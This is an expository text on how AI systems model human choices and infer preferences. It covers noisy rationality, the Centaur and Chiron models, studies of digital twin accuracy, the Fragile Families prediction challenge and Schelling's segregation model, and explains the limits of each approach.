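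Suppose a visitor is either a tea-lover, for whom tea is worth 1 and coffee 0, or a coffee-lover, for whom the values are reversed. Before seeing any choices, the AI considers both equally likely. With β at 1, a tea-lover chooses tea 73% of the time and a coffee-lover 27%. When the visitor chooses tea, the AI applies Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of evidence:

$$P(\text{tea-lover} \mid \text{tea}) = \frac{0.73 \times 0.5}{0.73 \times 0.5 + 0.27 \times 0.5} = 0.73$$

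A second choice of tea raises this to 88%. In general, if the visitor has chosen tea *n* more times than coffee, the probability is 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−β*n*</sup>). If the visitor has chosen each drink once, it is 50%.

With β at 3, a single choice of tea makes the AI 95% confident that the visitor prefers tea. Whether that confidence is justified depends on how consistent the visitor's choices really are. If the true β is 1 and the AI assumes 3, 27% of the people who choose tea once are coffee-lovers, but the AI puts the figure at 5%. After two teas the true figure is 12% and the AI's is 0.25%, so the AI is wrong nearly fifty times as often as it expects. An overconfident AI may stop asking questions too early and buy a year's supply of tea for someone who prefers coffee.

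In this example, the wrong β distorts the AI's confidence but not its best guess. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proved general results about which mistakes in the model of a person are harmless. A method that assumes perfect rationality tolerates no such mistakes. Assuming noisy rationality is much safer, because the method can still recover the right goals under many wrong descriptions of how people choose.

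With any of the standard models, an error about how much the person discounts the future, or about how actions lead to results, produces wrong conclusions about what the person wants. For example, a man might choose a biscuit now over a better meal in an hour. If the AI assumes he is patient, it will conclude that he doesn't much like the meal. If it wrongly believes he could have had both, it will conclude that he dislikes the meal, however carefully it calculates.

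*(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023), a survey of the field, reports the objection that real errors also follow patterns. Habitual errors, unlike random ones, don't cancel out over many observations. Suppose a visitor who loves coffee always takes the nearest cup, and the host always puts the tea in front. After ten visits, the AI will put the probability that the visitor loves tea above 99.99%, and more visits will push this mistaken estimate even higher.

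*Human irrationality* (2021) used simulations to measure how much a wrong assumption about a person's irrationality distorts a program's inferences. In one, a simulated person could look only a few steps ahead and walked to a nearby reward without seeing another one farther away. A program that assumed noisy rationality inferred that the distant reward could not be much better. Across the simulations, assuming the wrong type of irrationality made the inferences far worse than the irrationality itself did. When the program was given the correct type, the preferences of some irrational people were easier to infer than those of rational people.

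A perfectly rational tea-lover always chooses tea, whether it is slightly better or vastly better. A noisy tea-lover with β = 1 chooses it 73% of the time if the difference in value is 1 and 88% of the time if it is 2, so we can estimate how strong the preference is from how often they make mistakes.

### Odd goals and ordinary mistakes

Knowing the type of irrationality would therefore help a great deal, but conduct alone can't supply it. Suppose someone has chosen tea on 73% of a very large number of visits. All of these descriptions fit exactly:

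| What the person values | How the person chooses | Chance of tea |
|---|---|---|
| Tea at 1, coffee at 0 | β = 1 | 73% |
| Tea at ⅓, coffee at 0 | β = 3 | 73% |
| Coffee at 1, tea at 0 | β = −1, picking the worse option more often | 73% |
| Neither more than the other | From habit, reaching for the tea 73% of the time | 73% |

The first two rows agree because the formula contains only the product of β and *U*, so a weak preference followed carefully produces the same choices as a strong one followed carelessly. The third row agrees with them because it reverses both the goal and the way of choosing, and the two reversals cancel out. More visits would not show which description is right, because all three always predict the same choices. Preferring simpler explanations would not reliably help either, because the third description is as simple as the first.

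We dismiss the third row because we already know things about people, such as that they forget, grab what is nearest and rarely aim at what they hate. A modeller has to assume such things or learn them from other evidence, such as whether the person regrets the choice or changes it when given more time. Even a plain statement like "I prefer coffee" needs interpreting, since the speaker may be polite or mistaken about themselves. Similarly, a patient's missed doses can be explained equally well by forgetfulness, dislike of the side effects or indifference to health, and each calls for different treatment.

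### Centaur, a language model trained on choices

A modeller can let a language model learn patterns from records of people's behaviour instead of deciding in advance how people choose. Binz's group, led from the Helmholtz Center in Munich, built a system called Centaur this way. They first collected 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 participants had made 10,681,650 choices. The experiments covered topics including gambling, memory, learning and planning. The group rewrote each participant's session as plain text, with the instructions followed by everything the participant saw and did, and called the collection Psych-101.

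They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, meaning they trained it further on narrower data. They left the original network unchanged and added a small set of adjustable numbers amounting to 0.15% of its size. During training, only the participants' responses counted towards the error, so Centaur learned to predict what people chose rather than how psychologists word their instructions. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

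To use Centaur, a researcher supplies an experiment's instructions and one person's responses so far. Centaur returns a probability for each possible next response. It models that person only to the extent that their earlier responses show how they differ from others.

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They scored it by the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each actual response, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, unmodified Llama 0.58 and the psychologists' specialised models 0.56, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 64%, 56% and 57% for the actual response. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment, but each of those models had to use a single set of parameter values for everybody, whereas psychologists normally fit the values to each participant.

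Further tests used experiments absent from the training data. One changed a task's story from spaceships to magic carpets, and another added a third option to a two-option gambling task. Centaur outperformed both Llama and the specialised models on each. It also outperformed Llama on logical reasoning, which Psych-101 does not cover, scoring 1.65 against Llama's 1.92 (lower is better). Centaur also accounted for more of the variation in people's response times than the other models.

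### Whether Centaur models thought

Binz's group presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) tested whether it even uses the task instructions. They changed the text Centaur received for the four tasks it had predicted best. In one version they deleted the instructions, in another they replaced them with an order to answer "J" every time, and in the third they deleted everything except the participant's responses.

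Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when it had no instructions or false ones, and on two when it had only the responses. A model that followed the false instructions would have answered "J" every time and scored badly. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur doesn't truly understand the tasks and relies on statistical cues, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate answers.

The false order to answer "J" every time is a weaker test than it looks, because the text still contained the participant's earlier responses, which were not all "J". A good forecaster would expect the person to carry on as before. The result with responses alone is harder to dismiss, though Centaur predicted better on every task when it had the full text. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took no part in either study, said in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* that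 four tasks do not refute the whole programme but are enough to shift the burden of proof.

Hanbo Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu similarly found, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, that much of Centaur's advantage came from patterns in people's earlier choices. When they removed this history, Centaur did worse than specialised models on some tasks. An AI dealing with somebody new has no such history, so Centaur's reported scores probably overstate how well it would initially predict that person's behaviour.

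A model can also predict single choices well and still behave unlike a person when it makes a series of choices on its own. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) explain this in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* with a game in which one of two slot machines pays out more often, and the two swap halfway through. A model that always predicts "the same as last time" is right on most turns, because people mostly repeat themselves. But if it plays the game itself, it never switches machines.

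When Centaur played 100 rounds of such a game, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never adapted. The comparison was with a simulated learner, not people. On a card-sorting test that people do well, Centaur was far more likely than human participants to keep following old rules after they had changed.

The two groups disagree about a third game, in which people explore more when they have more turns left. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur earned about as much as people did when it played the game, 54.1 points against 52.8, and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that its choices did not improve over the turns as people's do, or change with the number of turns left. The groups measured different things, and a player can score about as well as people do without playing the way they do. This weakness may not matter for predicting one reply to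 one reminder, but it matters a great deal for an AI that has to predict replies to a month of reminders, because each simulated reply feeds into the next.

Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of thought at all. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, point out that a theory of the mind rules out some possibilities. No serious theory allows memories that become easier to recall over time, for example, but a network like Centaur could learn to reproduce data from creatures with such memories. *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that the system ignores basic human limits and behaves implausibly when given absurd instructions. In a *Science* news report, O'Grady (2025) mentions critics' complaints that it recalls too many digits and reacts with superhuman speed.

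In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues tried to match Centaur with ordinary language models not trained on human choices. On one planning task, models given only a way to look up a description of the task fitted people's behaviour about as well as Centaur did. The researchers compare inferring that a model thinks like a person because its output is human-like to inferring that an aeroplane works like a bird because both fly.

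These arguments refute the claim about theory. But an ethical calculus needs forecasts, and a model can make useful forecasts without explaining anything. The lack of a mechanism becomes a practical problem when the AI considers an action that the training records don't cover.

Centaur seems to have learned more than superficial patterns in at least one area close to its training data. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) had AI agents invent theories of how people choose between products, testing them only on Centaur's simulated choices. They then compared the theories with real people's choices in ten new experiments. The best theory's predictions of the share of people who would choose each product were typically off by about 14 percentage points. Two classic theories, which assume that people follow the best expert or count points in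 favour, were off by about 33 and 40. In the best theory, which combines these two, a person looks for one decisive difference, starting with the most reliable information, and weighs everything up if there isn't one.

### Helpful models are less like people

Most people who simulate others with AI use an ordinary chatbot. Companies make chatbots by taking a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and training it further to follow requests and give correct answers. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of this further training. For this test, the researchers assembled Psych-201, which has 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people and covers more children and more countries than its predecessor, Psych-101.

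In a comparison of base models from three open families with their post-trained versions, the base model predicted people better in almost every pair. Prediction worsened by an average of 0.11 standard deviations after training to follow instructions and 0.14 after training to reason. These effects are small but have grown. In Alibaba's Qwen family, the drop from instruction training rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, even though the base models kept getting better at predicting people.

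The loss was largest for reasoning and language tasks. The paper attributes this to people's reliance on rules of thumb and their characteristic errors, which base models pick up from human writing and lose when trained to give correct answers. Further training can also improve predictions. Centaur, which Binz's group trained on human choices, predicted people better than its base model by 0.28 standard deviations on tasks new to it. Telling a model a participant's age, nationality, education and similar details barely changed how well it predicted that person.

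Language models also tend to portray people as more rational than they are. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) lists this "hyper-rationality" among five recurring distortions in digital twins, here meaning chatbots that answer as a particular person after being given that person's record in a prompt. A hyper-rational model would predict that people accept the coin toss that wins 150 or loses 100. If it also inferred goals, it would make the same mistake as the AI that set β too high and inferred a firm preference from one cup of tea.

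Adding a few known biases to a chatbot might not fix this. Sun and colleagues had 12 language models choose between products in settings that make people think of either luxuries or necessities. The models' choices shifted as people's do, and on average the models were more than twice as likely to pick the expensive product in the luxury setting. But the luxury setting made a model give both more weight to quality and less weight to price, as the theory predicts for people, in only 26% of the combinations of model and setting.

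Sun and colleagues had the models make their own choices rather than predict other people's, and compared those choices with a theory rather than with people's answers to the same questions. Still, a model that gets the shift right for the wrong reason could mislead an AI that is about to change the price.

### Chiron

In November 2026, Ye, Huo and colleagues introduced Chiron in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* to correct several of these faults. They fine-tuned an open Qwen model on three tasks together.

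Chiron first scores a person on 109 psychological traits and states, such as conscientiousness or anxiety, using their questionnaire answers, essays or social media posts. It takes the scores directly from the neural network's internal numbers instead of generating them as text, because chatbots asked to write scores tend to produce ones that are too flattering and too similar from person to person.

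In the second task, Chiron receives some of a person's answers and predicts others that the researchers have withheld. The third task is to reproduce the results of experiments on groups. Published papers usually report only averages and spreads, so Ye's team invented virtual participants and adjusted their answers until each group matched the published figures. The team then trained Chiron to produce answers with the same variety.

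On the prediction task, Chiron answered 50.4% of withheld questions correctly, averaged over 29 domains. Three leading models, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, scored between 39.3% and 41.8% from the same records. Chiron came first in 28 of the domains. In the four domains it had not trained on, its accuracy fell to 39.1%, compared with 37.0% for the best of the others.

Twenty-three of the 29 domains are questionnaires or attitude surveys. In one example, Chiron uses someone's views on family and work to predict how justifiable they will say it is to cheat on tax. Someone who calls cheating unjustifiable may still cheat. An AI therefore can't treat the 50.4% as a measure of how often Chiron would correctly predict what people do.

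Chiron's biggest advantage is in estimating how strongly an intervention affects a group. Psychologists often report this as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) of answers within the groups. If a message raises average support by 0.5 points and answers have a standard deviation of 1, *d* is 0.5. If simulated people are too alike, their answers might have a standard deviation of only 0.2, and the same rise would give a *d* of 2.5.

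Chiron's estimates of *d* were off by 0.22 on average across 25 effects from eight studies it had not been trained on. The leading models were off by 1.25 to 3.90, and the unmodified Qwen model by 0.80. Chiron also predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 90.5% of cases, compared with 78.6% to 83.3% for the other models. An average error of 0.22 is still large, because many useful interventions have effects of about that size.

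Chiron did worse on a score for predicting which results would be statistically significant. It correctly predicted 20 of the real effects, while the others predicted 29 to 31, but it also correctly predicted no effect in 14 cases, compared with 2 to 5 for the others. It was right in 34 of 53 tests, about as often as they were. The others mostly erred by predicting effects that did not exist, which could lead an AI to interfere with people needlessly. Chiron more often missed real effects, so an AI relying on it could fail to offer help that would have worked.

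Chiron learned about individuals from their answers and about interventions from the results for whole groups. None of its tests measured how well it predicts the effect of an intervention on a particular person. The medicine assistant needs that prediction before it sends a reminder.

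## How accurately digital twins predict individuals

Unlike Centaur and Chiron, which learned from the behaviour of thousands of people, a digital twin imitates one particular person. Researchers test a twin by asking it and the person the same new questions and comparing their answers.

Two large studies seem to disagree about how accurately digital twins predict individuals. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built twins that matched their person's answers to about 73% of survey questions, while the people repeated about 80% of their own answers two weeks later. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) found that a twin given a person's answers to over 500 questions predicted that person hardly more accurately than a chatbot with no personal data. The studies used different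 questions, personal data and measures of accuracy, which account for much of the disagreement.

### From a record to a twin

Most twins need only a prompt containing the person's record and the new question, without any training. In *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations*, Venkat, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran 19 studies this way for about 1.1 cents per completed twin, far less than paying a person to fill in a survey.

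Park's team collected an unusually full record of 1,052 US adults. An AI interviewer spoke with each person for about two hours, asking for their life story and views on society and asking follow-up questions. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. The participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, filled in a personality questionnaire and played five games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. For a revision in November 2026, the team ran the twins on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. They removed each test question from the twin's record and dropped 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions.

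Peng's team used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset that Toubia, Gui and colleagues introduced in *Database Report* (2025). It contains answers from 2,058 people in the United States to more than 500 questions, including 19 personality tests, tests of reasoning and choices about money. The team invited these people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. It then ran the same studies on their digital twins, mostly using OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

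### Why a high score can mean little

When a question has a few separate answers, accuracy is the share that the twin gets exactly right. On a scale, Peng and colleagues also gave credit for coming close:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\text{average distance between twin and person}}{\text{length of the scale}}$$

If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Random answers scored 0.629, because a guess rarely misses by much unless the person's answer is near one end of the scale. Twins with the full record scored 0.748, which is about a third of the way from the random score to a perfect score of 1.

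Counting exact matches has the same problem. On the General Social Survey, random guessing got 35% right, and predicting the most common answer for everyone got 59.3%.

A perfect score isn't a realistic maximum either, because people misread questions, change their minds or have no settled opinion. In Park's study, people gave the same answer two weeks later 79.5% of the time. Researchers often adjust for this by dividing a twin's accuracy by the rate at which people repeat their own answers (test-retest agreement). Kinzinger and Hartmann report that the original Twin-2K-500 twins scored about 0.72 before the adjustment and 0.88 after it.

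This adjustment makes weak methods look better than they are. Giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% (59.3 ÷ 79.5) without any knowledge of individuals. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between the most common answer's score and the retest figure a twin closes. Park's best twins closed 67% of that gap, and twins with only demographic data closed 5%.

Test-retest agreement isn't a strict upper limit on a twin's accuracy either. Suppose someone answers yes to a question 80% of the time, depending on their mood. Any two of their answers agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a twin that always answers yes matches 80% of their answers.

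None of these scores measures how well twins capture differences between people. The correlation across people does. It is 1 when the twins' answers rise and fall exactly in step with their people's, and 0 when they are unrelated. Peng and colleagues imagine two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins with only demographic data might answer 3 for both, while twins with the full record might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by 1, so both sets of twins are equally accurate, but only the answers based on the full record show who feels less in control. In the real data for this question, the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but the accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

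An assistant that can remind only some of its patients needs to rank them correctly, so it needs a high correlation between predictions and actual behaviour. To judge whether one patient's chance of taking a pill is above a break-even point, it also needs the predicted chance to be accurate, which correlation doesn't measure. If every twin's answer were exactly 2 points too high, the correlation would still be perfect.

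### What an interview adds

Park's twins answered 150 questions from the General Social Survey, covering subjects such as politics, religion and family:

| Source of the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Twin with demographic data | 60.4% |
| Twin with survey answers | 69.3% |
| Twin with interview | 69.4% |
| Twin with interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
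| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions based on data such as a person's age, race and politics were hardly more accurate than predicting the same answer for everyone. The interview and the survey answers each raised accuracy by about nine points, and together they raised it by twelve.

Much of the gain came from a small part of the interview. When the team randomly removed 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. It also found that participants had directly stated the answer to about one test question in ten and had said enough to infer the answer to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

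The fuller record also made the twins more individual. Twins with demographic data agreed with their own person 61% of the time and with a generic simulation, which represented no particular person, 75% of the time. Twins with the interview and survey answers agreed with their own person 73% of the time and with the generic simulation 64% of the time. They also predicted personality more accurately, with an average error of 0.47 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.65 for twins with demographic data. When people retook the personality test themselves, the average error was 0.30.

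The results were different for the games, in which players decided, for instance, how much money to share with a stranger or whether to trust one. On a scale from 0 to 1, twins with demographic data missed people's choices by 0.27 on average, and twins with the interview and survey answers missed by 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have missed by 0.28. When people were retested, their own choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. The twins tended to choose whatever earned the most money, and giving them more data about a person did not make them do so less.

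Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. The survey and the personality test recorded what people said about themselves and the world. Of the measures the team used to score individual twins, only the games recorded conduct, which is what *P*(*h* | *a*) is about.

Three of the authors co-founded Simile, which develops simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth holds equity in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but revised the paper afterwards.

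### Nineteen new studies

Peng's 19 studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing people were to share a news article or apply for a job:

| Source of the prediction | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Chatbot with no personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Twin with demographic data | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Twin with full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

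Twins given over 500 of a person's answers were 0.002 more accurate than twins given only demographic data, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The answers helped more with telling people apart, but the correlation was still weak, at 0.197. If answers followed a bell curve, twins with this correlation would put two randomly chosen people in the right order about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

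Peng and colleagues sort the errors into five distortions. One, which they call insufficient individuation, is that the twins were too alike. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers of the chatbot with no personal data (an average distance of 0.175) than to those of the people they modelled (0.252). They were closest to the answers of twins with only demographic data (0.132), which is evidence of stereotyping.

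Twins were also more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate political views, a form of representation bias. This raises a question of fairness as well as accuracy. In Park's study, fuller records narrowed the gap in accuracy between education groups from 6.9 percentage points to 2.7, so some of the bias may be correctable.

The fourth distortion is an ideological bias towards a favourable view of people and technology. Twins were more likely than the people they modelled to believe that others can be trusted, and more willing to accept algorithms in hiring. The last distortion is hyper-rationality. People tend to stick with whatever option is already selected for them, and the twins reproduced this tendency in a classic experiment but not in a new one. The classic result was probably in the language model's training data, so a twin that passes tests based on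 famous experiments may still fail in an unfamiliar situation.

### Why the two studies disagree

Scoring explains part of the difference. Peng and colleagues point out that the original version of Park's paper calculated correlations across questions for each person, whereas they calculated them across people for each question. Even a generic twin does well across questions, because most people agree on which things to rate high or low. But scoring can't explain the whole difference. On survey questions with ordered answers, the revised version of Park's paper estimates a correlation of 0.64 between the twins' answers and those of the people they model, compared with 0.76 between people's own answers when they were tested twice. The fuller record also improved the twins' accuracy by twelve points in Park's study but by almost nothing in Peng's.

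Park's team also used a newer model, which probably made some difference. But Peng's team tried several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and no version had a correlation above 0.232. Using Centaur, the model trained on people's choices, made the predictions worse.

Accuracy seems to depend most on how closely the record of a person matches the test. Park's interview and test both covered family, religion, work and politics, and the survey record included the person's other answers to the same survey. Someone's views on one moral question are a good guide to their views on another. Peng's twins, by contrast, predicted someone's reaction to an unfamiliar news article from their results on personality tests and reasoning puzzles.

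Both teams ran a check that supports this explanation. They trained decision trees, an older kind of machine learning, on other people's answers to the question they wanted to predict. The trees got 72.6% right in Park's study, almost the same as the twins, but in Peng's the correlation stayed below 0.29 even after training on 650 people. Because the trees did well on Park's questions and badly on Peng's without using a language model, the main limit in Peng's study was probably how little relevant information the record contained.

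Some of the difference remains unexplained. Neither paper reports a test of Opus 5.5, or of twins with interview transcripts, on Peng's 164 outcomes. Some of those outcomes may also be hard to predict because people would answer differently a second time. In Park's games, two hours of conversation did not help the twins predict people's choices, but instability doesn't explain that failure because the choices had a retest correlation of 0.90.

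### Lost minorities and old news

An ethical calculus needs a probability for each response, but a twin normally gives a single answer. If 70% of people with a certain record would say yes, their twins match the most people by always answering yes. The twins are then right about 70% of these people, but their answers don't show that the other 30% would have said no.

For *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, built twins of real members of its survey panel and ran them on Claude Opus 4.6. According to Pew's *Methodology* (2026), each twin had the person's demographic data, 71 of their earlier survey answers and a short commentary by another model on patterns in the profile. Across nearly 300 questions, the share of twins giving an answer differed from the share of people giving it by 12 percentage points on average. Nearly half the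 questions had at least one answer that no twin chose. Pew's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) reports that 98% of the twins thought China gained more than the United States from trade between the two countries, compared with 42% of the people.

If a twin tells the medicine assistant "I'd take it", the patient's chance of taking the pill could be 55% or 95%. With the original values, a reminder is worth sending only if it raises that chance by more than 20 percentage points, which the assistant can't work out from one answer with a reminder and one without. It would have to ask the twin for probabilities and check them against what patients do. When the twin predicts a 70% chance, patients should take the pill about 70% of the time.

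Pew's twins also overstated how much people know. When asked which right the First Amendment to the US Constitution guarantees, 98% of the twins gave the correct answer, compared with 52% of people. An assistant that relied on such a twin to decide whether to explain something would often leave out an explanation the person needed.

Twins also go out of date. Between January and April 2026, approval of President Trump fell from 37% to 34% among the US adults Pew surveyed. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) reports that the twins predicted 46% both times. Most of the error was among Republicans and people who lean Republican. In April, 88% of their twins approved, but only 69% of the people did. The twins were based on survey answers Pew had collected in 2025, before many of these people changed their minds.

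### When a twin can replace a question

Imperfect twins might still let researchers survey fewer people. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) propose a test they call statistical substitutability. Twins pass if adding their answers to a smaller survey gives an estimate that is valid and at least as precise as one from surveying everyone.

To combine digital twins with a survey of real people, researchers first average the twins' answers for a large group. They then survey some real people, measure how far those people's twins are off on average, and correct for it. The correction removes any constant error, but the method reduces the number of people they need to survey only if the twins also show who is above or below the average. If ρ is the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's, twins can replace at most a fraction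 ρ² of the people surveyed. Replacing one person in ten takes a correlation of at least 0.32, and replacing half takes at least 0.71. Peng's average correlation of 0.197 would replace at most about 4%.

Wang's team applied this to 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500, each comparing two groups under different conditions. They first subtracted each group's average, so that predicting a difference between the groups, such as one wording of a question raising everyone's answers, would not raise the correlation. The remaining correlations had a median of 0.028 and a maximum of 0.260. The team then simulated studies that had reached only 90% of their intended participants, with 500 runs for each experiment at its original size, and found that the twins never made up for the missing 10%.

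One experiment tested how the framing of a choice affects people's decisions. Changing the framing shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and their twins' answers by 0.94, so the twins predicted the average effect reasonably well. But within the groups, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' was 0.003, so the twins gave no information about which people would answer higher or lower than the rest.

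These twins ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small and now old model, so Wang and colleagues tried six models, including GPT-5.4, on predicting how Democrats and Republicans think the other party sees them. This should have been easier because the answers depend partly on party membership, which the twins were given. The best model's average correlation was 0.222. Richer descriptions of each person brought some models closer to the human averages and moved others further away.

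In the medicine case, even a high correlation would not be enough, because an assistant could know who usually takes their pills without knowing whose behaviour a reminder would change. Nobody can observe the same patient on the same evening both with and without a reminder. An assistant could estimate the effect by sending reminders on randomly chosen evenings and comparing how often pills are taken with and without them. It could then check the twin's predictions against those results.

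Twins are more useful when combined with a person's real answers. *SYN-DIGITS* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used twins to predict how 500 people had rated films. Simply asking the twins for a rating gave a correlation of 0.349 with the real ratings. Adding the person's ratings of other films to the prompt raised it to 0.406. The third method used the twins' ratings to learn which films tend to appeal to the same viewers, then applied that pattern to each person's real ratings of other films, which raised the correlation to 0.516. The twins were better at representing which films appeal to the same viewers than at representing any one person's taste.

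### Predicting a child's life six years ahead

An AI that weighs long-term consequences has to predict how people's lives will turn out, as well as how they will answer questions. The best-known test of this is the Fragile Families Challenge, which ended in 2017, before researchers had today's language models. It drew on a study that followed more than 4,000 US families for 15 years. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* describes how 160 teams used data from each child's birth to age nine to try to predict six outcomes when the child was 15, including layoffs and evictions.

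The organisers scored the predictions by comparing their squared errors with those from predicting the average for everyone:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared error of the predictions}}{\text{average squared error of predicting the average}}$$

A score of 0 means the predictions were no better than predicting the average for everyone, and 1 means they were perfect. For school grades, the teams had 12,942 pieces of information on each child and the known grades of 2,121 children to learn from. The best score was 0.19, which means the typical error was only 10% smaller than from predicting the average grade for every child. Predictions of the other five outcomes were also poor. Measuring accuracy would have hidden how poor they were. For example, only 6% of the families in the training data had experienced an eviction, so a model that never predicted one would have been right about 94%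 of them.

The result of 0.19 corresponds to a correlation of at least 0.44, more than double the average for Peng's twins, but it is still a weak basis for deciding how to treat a particular child.

### Ignorance and chance

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, went back to 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed. They divided the expected error into two parts:

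$$E\big[(Y - f(X))^2\big] = \underbrace{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)\big]}_{\text{irreducible error}} + \underbrace{E\big[(E[Y \mid X] - f(X))^2\big]}_{\text{learning error}}$$

*Y* is what happens to a child, *X* is the child's record and *f*(*X*) is the model's prediction. Irreducible error arises when children with identical records have different outcomes. Learning error arises when the model wrongly estimates their average outcome.

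Suppose that half the children with the same record end up with a grade average of 2.5 and half with 3.5. The best possible prediction from that record is 3.0, which has an average squared error of 0.25. If a model predicts 3.2 instead, its error is 0.29, of which 0.04 is learning error. More training data or a better method could remove the 0.04, but reducing the other 0.25 would require more information about the children.

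The interviews showed where that kind of error came from. A girl whom Lundberg and colleagues call Bella had a happy childhood, but her father died and she later dropped out of school. Charles, a boy at an online school, mostly did well. But in the term that counted for the prediction, he was working in the basement, where he often played video games, and he reported a grade average of 1.75. The best model had predicted 3.15. These events all happened after data collection ended, when the children were nine.

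Other errors arose because the survey didn't record things it could have, such as the friendships that mattered a great deal to one girl, or because its answer categories were very broad. Better questions would reduce these errors, but the interviews did not reveal a short list of missing questions that would have made the predictions much better for everyone.

*Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review of the subject, notes that the teams tended to make large errors about the same children, and concludes that some individuals are intrinsically hard to predict. The errors don't establish this, because all the teams worked from the same records. Every team would have missed Charles's move to the basement, whether or not he was unusual. The shared errors show that changing the algorithm wouldn't have helped much, but not whether different data would have.

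*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, suggests that people's lives may be inherently unpredictable six years ahead. Some outcomes seem easier to predict from old records. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports predictions from essays by people born in Britain in 1958 that were about as accurate as those from genetic data or expert assessments, or more accurate. Education builds up over many years, so one bad term probably affects a person's overall education less than it affects that term's grades.

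Digital twins make both learning errors and irreducible errors. In the film experiment, using the same information better improved the predictions, so part of the error was learning error. Peng's decision trees did badly even though they could learn from hundreds of people's answers to the same question, which suggests that the irreducible error is large.

How much error is irreducible depends on the record and on the time between the record and the outcome. If the AI can ask again, it can learn about some events that happened after the record was made. No extra detail about Charles at nine would have predicted the basement, but asking him during that term where he was doing his schoolwork might have been enough.

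## How societies are simulated and how far the forecasts hold

Some decisions, such as changing a tax or the order of posts on a social network, affect a whole population. An AI making such a decision could misjudge many individuals and still predict the overall effect well, if its errors cancelled out. But it would also have to account for how people influence one another, which separate digital twins leave out. A social simulation puts many modelled people in a shared setting, lets them interact, and records what the group does.

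### Mild preferences and divided neighbourhoods

Until recently, most social simulations were agent-based models, in which a programmer writes the rules that each simulated person, or "agent", follows. The best-known example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, from around 1970. It takes four steps:

1. Scatter people from two groups, blue and red, at random over a grid, leaving some squares empty.
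2. For each person, count the neighbours on the eight surrounding squares and work out what share belong to the same group.
3. Move anyone whose share is below a threshold, say 30%, to an empty square.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nobody wants to move.

The groups in this town separate even though everyone is content to be outnumbered two to one. On average, about half of a person's neighbours belong to their own group at the start, and typically around 70% do by the end.

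Suppose a blue person will stay only if at least 30% of their neighbours are blue. With three blue neighbours out of eight, or 37.5%, the person stays. If one of the three moves away, two of the remaining seven are blue, or 29%, so the person leaves too. Other blue people nearby then lose a blue neighbour, which may push some of them below 30%. Each blue person who moves also makes their new area bluer, which may drive out someone red. A perfect model of one resident's preferences would not reveal this outcome, because it depends on how residents respond to one another.

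Schelling's model shows one way segregation could arise, but not that any real city became segregated that way. It leaves out discriminatory laws, for example. An AI that relied on it might try to change residents' preferences in a city where landlords had caused the segregation by refusing tenants.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SOCIOVERSE2*, describe a general scheme for social simulations that fits on one line:

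$$B_t = f(P, E_t), \qquad E_{t+1} = g(E_t, B_t)$$

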